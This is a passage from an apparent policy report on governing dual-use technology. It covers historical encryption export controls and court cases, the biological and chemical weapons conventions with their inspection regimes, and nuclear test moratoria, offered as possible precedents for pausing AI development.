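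Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Both could be right if authors gradually stopped using the procedure but nobody formally abolished it, which would make it a zombie in Gray's sense. Wallerstein had already pointed out that the review depended on unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew one another, and the reviewing agency understood the subject as well as they did. Those conditions disappeared once companies and programmers everywhere wanted encryption.

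### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The review of cryptography was part of a wider argument over whether American universities were helping the Soviet military. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the question in the National Academy of Sciences' report *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of valuable technology, but found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Spying, illegal trade and legal purchases of equipment did more damage.

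Corson's panel recommended leaving university research entirely open unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- it was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
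- the United States was the only source, or any other friendly source had equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies failed this test because it offered no significant military advantage, and aerodynamics failed because the science was mature and changed slowly. If research met the test and would soon lead to military products, the panel wanted the government to consider classifying it and to strictly protect whatever it classified. For a few "gray areas", such as parts of microelectronics, the government could write limited restrictions into research contracts. It could exclude citizens of certain countries from a project or take up to 60 days to request changes to a paper, but it could not veto publication.

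The argument was partly practical, since universities could not monitor every seminar and conversation. The panel also favoured "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country would be safer innovating quickly than hiding what it knew. This approach depends on American industry using new findings faster than its rivals do, and it is less reassuring when a single result could cause serious harm. The panel allowed for such cases, but it doubted that the cryptographers' voluntary review would suit other fields.

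President Reagan adopted much of this advice in September 1985. His directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), states that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies are to classify the work. This was simpler than Corson's scheme, which had an intermediate category between classified and open research.

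The directive forbids other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out this loophole. The exception matters because the export control laws are statutes. Still, the policy has lasted, and the Defense Department later reaffirmed it in a memorandum reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The policy does not cover industrial development, so it did not protect companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad.

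### What the 40-bit and 56-bit limits meant

The United States classed most encryption products as munitions until 1996. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was often impossible for companies that sold through shops and distributors. Officials could refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere. GAO found that the NSA played a major part in deciding which products stayed on the munitions list and which could be exported.

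In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for products that used either of two approved methods with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so an attacker may have to try about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each added bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities. Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month. At the same speed, a 56-bit message would have taken about 5,500 years.

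These figures assume that the attacker has only one computer and no better method than trying every key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. Two months later the government let companies export 56-bit products more freely.

A fixed limit on key length made the permitted products less secure over time, because attackers could search faster while the keys stayed the same length. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months, a key effectively loses one bit of protection in that time. A fixed limit on computer speed, by contrast, catches more and more harmless products as computers improve.

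### Clipper and the retreat from 1996 to 2000

In April 1993, after AT&T had announced a telephone with 56-bit encryption, the government tried another approach, the Clipper chip. The chip used stronger, 80-bit encryption, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts, so that investigators with legal authority could decode calls. The government adopted the plan as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed it. Few people bought the devices. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption.

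Officials then used export licences to promote a similar idea, key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key for the authorities. American law did not limit encryption within the country, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the government hoped its export rules would influence domestic products too, because most companies did not want the expense of making two versions.

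| Date | Change to the export rules |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and allowed 56-bit exports for two years by firms that promised to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | Freed most 56-bit products from the key recovery condition, and allowed stronger ones for some buyers, such as insurance companies |
| January 2000 | Allowed keys of any length for most buyers after a technical review, with tighter rules for foreign governments |
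| July 2000 | Removed licence requirements for the European Union and several other allies |

By 1996 expert advice had turned against the controls. The National Research Council's panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and many critics had expected it to support the government. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees that considered it, and the administration announced similar changes before the full House could vote. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a law that would have limited its discretion.

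Diffie and Landau also credit the growth of the internet and of open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. Loose groups of programmers in many countries wrote such software, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. The military had its own reason to want change, because it was trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, and manufacturers had little incentive to put strong encryption in those products if they couldn't export them.

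### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 over rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program online. A federal district judge in California held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She later ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement for official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one.

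That decision is no longer binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did, because the government issued its new rules and argued that the dispute was moot. The district judge's rulings remain on record, and other courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him, finding source code too functional to deserve First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new regulations. It also said that national security interests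 might justify regulating code because of what it can do.

The Sixth Circuit's holding binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. "Code is speech" is a fair summary of the Sixth Circuit's holding, but the holding doesn't make every restriction on code unconstitutional. Landau quotes an earlier Justice Department memorandum concluding that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed prior restraint on private researchers' cryptographic ideas.

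### Printed code, foreign products and lost sales

Publishing a program was the easiest way around the rules. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It used keys much longer than the export limit and soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. In the meantime, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book. Officials maintained that they could control code in electronic form but did not claim the same power over printed code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version and rebuilt the program, apparently without breaking American law.

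A determined buyer could also get strong encryption from foreign companies. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. But the count does not measure the products' quality or how many people used them, and most customers used whatever encryption came with popular American software.

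American companies said the controls were costing them business. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company executives, warned in the mid-1990s that the industry might lose up to $60 billion in sales and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, put the loss to the economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council's panel thought the cost was hard to estimate with confidence, but considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum for the affected market.

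The industry figures depended on guesses about how quickly customers would start demanding encryption and how many would refuse to buy a whole computer system without it. They also predated the main relaxation of the rules, so nobody could later check them against what happened under unchanged controls. The panel's figure is more credible as a lower limit, but it is little help in estimating how much larger the real loss was.

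### What the delay was worth to intelligence agencies

Export rules that stopped companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products could preserve much of the NSA's ability to gather intelligence, even while sufficiently motivated criminals and foreign governments obtained strong encryption elsewhere. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Encrypted messages stand out when few people use encryption, but widespread use of even weak encryption makes sorting much harder.

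Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years and reduced the use of encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales overseas, so many designed their products around what they could export. The rules had this substantial effect even though they could not stop a determined programmer from posting a file.

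It is less clear how much of the delay the rules caused. Inman recalls that encryption spread more slowly than he had feared because, outside governments, "there was no demand". Encrypted connections reached about half of web page visits only around 2017, long after the government had dropped the limits on key length. Expense, inconvenience and lack of interest evidently held encryption back too. The controls probably mattered most in the 1990s, when commercial demand was growing and they kept companies from meeting it.

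The public also cannot examine what the agencies learned in the meantime. The Department of Commerce determined that the controls were achieving their purpose, but it defined that purpose as denying exports that would harm national security or foreign policy, so its finding shows only that officials could refuse licences. Inman has since changed his priorities. After foreign hackers stole parts of the design for the F-35 fighter, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now be more interested in how quickly good encryption could reach companies.

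### FREAK and Logjam

Companies had added weak "export-grade" options to the software that secures web connections so that they could sell it abroad. Many servers still accepted these options in 2015, fifteen years after the export limits ended. That year, researchers described two attacks that exploited them, FREAK and Logjam.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In a FREAK attack, someone between them alters the browser's request to ask for export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key, the old export limit. RSA keys need to be far longer than the keys discussed above, because an attacker can factor a number in the key instead of trying every possible key. A flaw in several major browsers made them accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could factor the 512-bit number with around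 $100 of rented computing time and then read or change the traffic.

Logjam applied the same trick to the key exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so a browser without FREAK's flaw could still be vulnerable. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, which let an attacker do most of the calculation once and then break individual connections quickly. The researchers who discovered Logjam estimated that it initially affected about 8 percent of the million most popular web domains.

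Software makers share the blame because they had years to remove the old options. But they had created those options to satisfy the export rules, and the weakness exposed Americans as well as foreigners. Vermeer also connects export-grade encryption with flaws researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries.

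## Bans defined by purpose: biological and chemical weapons

Export limits on the strength of encryption went out of date as computers improved. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons avoid this problem by banning a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, treats any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds an amount that fits that use.

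If a chemist invents a new nerve agent tomorrow, it will be illegal as a weapon without anyone amending a list. Both treaties also go further than the 1925 Geneva Protocol. As the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) notes in *Biological Weapons Convention*, the protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so a state could obey it and still keep an arsenal.

### Why the same toxin can be a medicine or a weapon

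Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors inject tiny doses of it to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. Companies may make it for these uses, but an army that put it in a warhead would violate both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Similarly, police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

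Investigators can't observe intentions, but the wording about types and quantities gives them something to measure. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq, which denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme.

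Quantities are less useful for judging purpose when a government says it is studying weapons to defend against them, which both treaties allow. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment and planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that the biological convention makes an exception for protective work with germs but not for devices designed to spread them. They also suspected that the US government would have been alarmed to find another country running the same projects.

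A ban this broad can also cover conduct that its drafters did not have in mind. Carol Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The chemicals burned the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and defines a chemical weapon as broadly as the convention does. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn local assaults into chemical weapons crimes.

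### The Soviet biological programme

The biological convention has no inspectorate. Members that suspect a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, then a permanent member, was expanding its biological weapons programme as the treaty took effect.

Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s, ostensibly to make vaccines and other medical products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that a single plant in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

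The other members had one good opportunity to discover this. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists who questioned Soviet doctors in the 1980s found this explanation plausible. A research team confirmed that the laboratory was the source only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when it visited the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

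By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain, and in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. Russia agreed that year to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits petered out in the mid-1990s before outsiders had seen the main military laboratories. The largest germ weapons programme in history had run for about seventeen years while a ban on every conceivable germ weapon was in force.

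### How the chemical schedules work

The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the purpose-based ban but adds narrow lists to help enforce it. It sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Companies report their activities to their government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW then inspects a sample of the sites.

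| Category | Example | Peaceful use | A plant must declare its work above | Routine inspections possible above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none, apart from research on protection | Tiny laboratory amounts | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year (much less for a few highly toxic chemicals) | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
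| Unlisted organic chemicals | Acetone | Solvents | 200 tonnes a year in total | 200 tonnes a year in total |

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in ballpoint pen ink and textile dyes, but it is also one step away from mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. An ink factory that uses 40 tonnes of it a year must declare how much it used last year and how much it expects to use next year. Inspectors can arrive with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. They compare the factory's purchases with its stocks and its output of ink, and check that nobody on the site is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The factory may sell thiodiglycol abroad only to buyers in countries that have joined the convention.

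A smaller factory that uses 800 kilograms of the chemical a year doesn't have to declare it and will probably never be inspected. But if its owner sets the chemical aside to make mustard gas, it becomes a weapon under the treaty, even though the amount is below every threshold. If the larger factory turns some of its stock into mustard gas, the product falls under Schedule 1, and a whole country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes such as testing gas masks. Unlike a limit on the speed of exported computers, then, the thresholds determine only who has to report and admit inspectors, not what is legal.

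### The Australia Group's export lists

In the 1980s governments learned how easily a weapons programme could buy its ingredients on the open market. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol during its war with Iran, and Iraq made mustard gas from it. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

After UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons, Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their licensing. The Australia Group first met in 1985 and now has 43 members, including the European Union. It is informal and works much like the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agree on lists of chemicals, microbes and equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactors and fermenters of 20 litres or more, and each member requires licences to export them under its own law. If one member refuses a sale, the others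 are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

The group can cover goods that the treaty schedules leave out. Its list includes simple fluoride salts, which are used in toothpaste and metal finishing but can also help to make sarin. Governments can still license exports of listed chemicals, however. In January 2012, ten months into the Syrian uprising, British officials licensed exports of two of these salts to Syria for metal finishing. They revoked the licences that summer, before the exporter had shipped anything.

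Iran and several developing countries object that a club of richer exporters is denying them goods that the conventions entitle them to buy for peaceful purposes. The group's members reply that they refuse few licences and that the conventions also forbid them to help anyone acquire weapons. Both conventions contain both provisions, which is one reason the argument has lasted forty years.

### Stockpiles destroyed and sites inspected

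Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the convention. The United States had 28,600 tonnes at nine sites (Walker, 2021, *In Search of a Chemical Weapons-Free World*), and Russia had about 40,000 tonnes. Inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared agents. American workers destroyed the last sarin rocket in Kentucky on July 7, 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline.

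The destruction of chemical weapons under the convention is probably the largest verified disarmament of any class of weapon, but some of it would have happened anyway. Congress had ordered the US Army to destroy its ageing chemical stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. By Downs and colleagues' test of depth, the convention deserves more credit for verification and for discouraging replacements than for the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes.

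Inspecting industry is a never-ending job. According to IDSA (2013), an Indian defence research institute, governments had declared 5,382 industrial sites in 80 countries by 2013, and the OPCW had carried out 5,076 inspections, more than half of them at weapons sites. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year. At that rate, it would need about 22 years to visit every site on the 2013 list once, although it visits the riskier ones more often.

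The OPCW (2025) budgeted for only 210 industrial inspections in 2026, before a return to 241 in 2027. It set total spending for 2026 at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and called on 32 members to pay overdue contributions. India (2025), which wants the higher number of inspections, told the other members that 241 would restore the old level rather than increase it. The OPCW's budget is small by the standards of arms control, but destroying chemical weapons cost the United States alone roughly $40 billion. The biological convention has a support office of about four people, who organise meetings and collect voluntary reports.

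### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons program. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on several towns. Chlorine purifies drinking water and is on none of the three schedules. Under the purpose-based definition, dropping a cylinder of it on a town is still a chemical attack, so Syria couldn't defend itself by saying that chlorine was unlisted.

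The other OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research group. Only the Security Council could have imposed a heavier penalty, and Russia used its veto there to protect the Syrian government. In 2017 Russian vetoes also ended the joint UN and OPCW body that had been identifying who was behind the attacks. OPCW members responded the next year by voting to give that task to their own inspectorate.

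Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors back. By July 2025 the inspectors had visited four declared sites and five suspected ones. That month, the head of the OPCW (2025) said he had no doubt that the former authorities had "continuously, but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead his staff. "Unsuccessfully" overstates the inspectors' success. Over eleven years they had found many gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), so the deception didn't convince them. But they could not find out what was missing while Assad ruled, and the attacks went on. In August 2025 chemical weapons experts from the Assad regime revealed that another location held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW (2026) reports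 that its team postponed a visit there for security reasons and went in 2026.

### Novichok agents and Russia

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, disclosed it in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, but the negotiators did not include the agents in its schedules. Russia never declared them. Western governments knew something about them but kept quiet, apparently because publishing the formulas might have helped others make them.

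In March 2018 someone put a Novichok on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denies responsibility. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. This was the first amendment to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

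Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The laboratories found a related nerve agent whose exact structure was still not on the list. The poisoners might have had a legal argument if the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, but they had none under a ban based on purpose. The delay in updating the schedules meant only that nobody had to declare Novichoks to inspectors until 2020.

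A declaration threshold would hardly have helped in these cases anyway. The schedules are for detecting an army's stockpile, which requires tonnes of material, whereas an assassin needs only a few drops.

Russia has also been accused of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. At Ukraine's request, OPCW teams examined samples from the front line in 2024 and 2025 and confirmed that they contained a common riot control agent. The United States accuses Russian forces of using chloropicrin as well, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War and farmers now use to fumigate soil. Russia denies both charges. It lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in a 2023 election, a small punishment for a permanent member of the Security Council.

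### An inspection power that nobody has used

On paper, the chemical convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand a search of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The governing council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The inspectorate cannot begin an investigation unless a government requests it. Inspectors still rehearse, but many governments have not made all the arrangements inspectors would need. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for them, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies.

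Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection of another country. The accuser may have to reveal how it came by its suspicions, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, which is quite possible when the suspect has had days to clean up. It may also provoke a demand to search its own laboratories. Britain had an easier option in 2018, when it asked inspectors to collect samples on its own soil, in Salisbury. Ukraine, Germany and others have made similar requests. These visits can identify the poison, but not where it was made.

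Challenge inspections may deter cheating even though no one has requested one in almost thirty years. But after that long, a government planning to cheat would probably not worry much about facing one.

### The failed protocol of 2001 and the talks of 2026

Members of the biological convention tried to add inspections to it too. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations from high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and defence programmes. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, and members could have requested investigations of suspicious ones. In July 2001, when the draft was about 200 pages long, the United States rejected the whole approach. It argued that the visits would put defence and business secrets at risk without catching cheats. Many of its allies thought imperfect inspections would be better than none. The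 negotiations stopped, and the subject stayed off the agenda for two decades.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to reconsider verification, along with six other subjects. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, UN staff calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report as of August 2026. But that figure includes wording that delegates had accepted only informally, and some of them withdrew their support for such passages on the session's opening day. Even formal agreement on a paragraph lapses if the members fail to adopt the whole report, and any one member can block adoption.

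The unresolved passages were among the most important. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, although President Trump had promised the year before to lead an effort to enforce the convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls as deeply contested, with some states wanting easier access to materials and others insisting on their right to refuse exports. States have long had the same dispute over the Australia Group.

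Agreement on the draft would not bring inspections soon either. The draft would create a body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation, but on verification it would only set up another working group to discuss the options. The final session opened on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish. Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates in a message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

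### Why the two treaties have fared differently

Wasil and colleagues emphasise verification most, and the Soviet case supports them. Inspectors with a right of entry would have had a fair chance of noticing a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Iraqi case also supports them, although the Security Council imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and few governments would voluntarily give inspectors such powers.

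The biological convention, which has no inspections, has the better record on actual attacks, though. Investigators have not confirmed that any government has used biological weapons in war since 1975, whereas Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly while inspectors were working in the country. Guthrie gives the biological convention a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared.

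The weapons' limited military usefulness may deserve more of the credit for the bans' success. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. President Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because the country already had nuclear weapons. The convention therefore required little change from the United States. Soviet planners evidently valued germ weapons more, so it required much more of the Soviet Union, which broke it. Chemical weapons are much less effective against soldiers with masks and suits than against civilians in cellars, which helps explain why Syria kept using them after most armies had lost interest.

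Chemical weapons programmes are also easier to distinguish from civilian industry than biological ones. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of particular ingredients, so inspectors can learn something by comparing a factory's purchases with its sales. Because microbes multiply, a government could keep a few vials in a freezer, grow a large stock within weeks in equipment that also makes vaccines, and sterilise the tanks afterwards. A schedule based on tonnes would miss almost all of this activity.

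The same difference partly explains industry's attitude. American chemical companies helped to design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997, warning that they might lose $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. Drug companies were much less supportive of visits under the biological protocol. A chemical inspector can check the quantities of a well-known compound without learning much of commercial value, but the microbe a drug company grows may be its most valuable secret.

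These explanations are hard to separate with only two treaties to compare, because nearly all of them favour inspecting chemicals. Comparing members of the chemical convention is more informative, because the same definition, schedules and inspectors apply to all of them. Most have apparently complied, and most did not want chemical weapons. Syria's government was fighting for its survival and had a protector on the Security Council. The inspectors could document its violations but could not stop them.

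## Moratoria on whole activities: nuclear tests, human cloning and embryo editing

Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty have to work out what a factory's products are for. A ban on a whole activity avoids that question, because any instance of the activity is a breach. Governments or scientists have tried such bans on nuclear explosions, human cloning and the editing of human embryos, and people who want to pause AI development sometimes cite these bans as precedents. Nuclear testing allows the closest comparison between bans of different scope, because much the same governments tried four scopes in less than forty years.

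### The first halt to nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

By the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were regularly exploding nuclear weapons in the open air to test new designs. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one man's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a tentative US government estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer.

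The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether violations could be detected, so scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did too. All three countries held a last round of tests that autumn and then stopped.

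This moratorium covered every nuclear explosion, but it had no treaty, control posts or inspectors. Diplomats were supposed to agree on these while it lasted, but failed. The Americans produced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, a conclusion that later turned out to be wrong. They also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, opponents in Washington took this as proof that nobody could verify a complete ban, while the Soviet delegation dismissed it as an excuse.

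Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice before any new test. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with more explosive power than all previous tests combined. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, at first with only small underground tests.

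The halt had lasted almost three years without a known violation by any of the three countries. But a Soviet test series on that scale must have taken months to prepare, and the moratorium did not forbid preparation. The halt depended on each government still thinking the political benefit of stopping outweighed the military benefit of testing, and by 1961 both militaries were pressing hard to resume.

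### How detection shaped the treaties of 1963 and 1974

The averages below include every country's tests and come from the yearly totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. They cover the five calendar years before and after each step, except for the moratorium, which included only two full calendar years.

| Step | What it prohibited | How others could check | Tests per year before | Tests per year after |
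|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 moratorium | All tests by three countries | Nothing agreed | 49 | 1.5 |
| 1963 treaty | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Each country's own instruments | 74 | 67 |
| 1974 treaty, observed from 1976 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Own instruments, with an exchange of data once ratified | 51 | 57 |
| 1996 treaty | All nuclear explosions | A global network, with inspections once in force | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

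Negotiations for a complete ban resumed under President Kennedy but stalled over inspections. The United States wanted 12 to 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and eventually lowered its demand to seven. Khrushchev never offered more than three. He regarded inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

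Open-air tests did not raise this problem, because they scatter radioactive debris that other countries can detect from outside the testing country. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and took ten days to agree on everything else. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty does not provide for inspections.

The negotiators drew the line according to which tests could be detected, but it also suited the people who built weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised them that a programme of underground tests would continue. The table shows that the total number of tests fell little, even though the figure before the treaty includes two years with almost no tests. The explosions did become smaller. Soviet tests released about 220 megatons in 1961 and 1962, and only about 38 megatons in all the years after 1963.

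The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout, but weapons development continued underground at greater expense. The treaty also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. The National Academies found that little serious effort was made to negotiate one over the next fourteen years.

France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Some American and Soviet underground tests also violated the treaty by spreading radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between the two governments not to criticise each other publicly over these breaches. Both preferred tolerating leaks to endangering a treaty that still allowed them to test.

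The 1974 treaty limited the size of tests instead of their location. President Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, wanted an agreement to sign at a summit in Moscow that summer. The two sides chose 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, because explosions above that size were easy to detect without inspectors. The limit was also loose. Roughly 450 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, and critics at the time called the threshold so high as to be meaningless.

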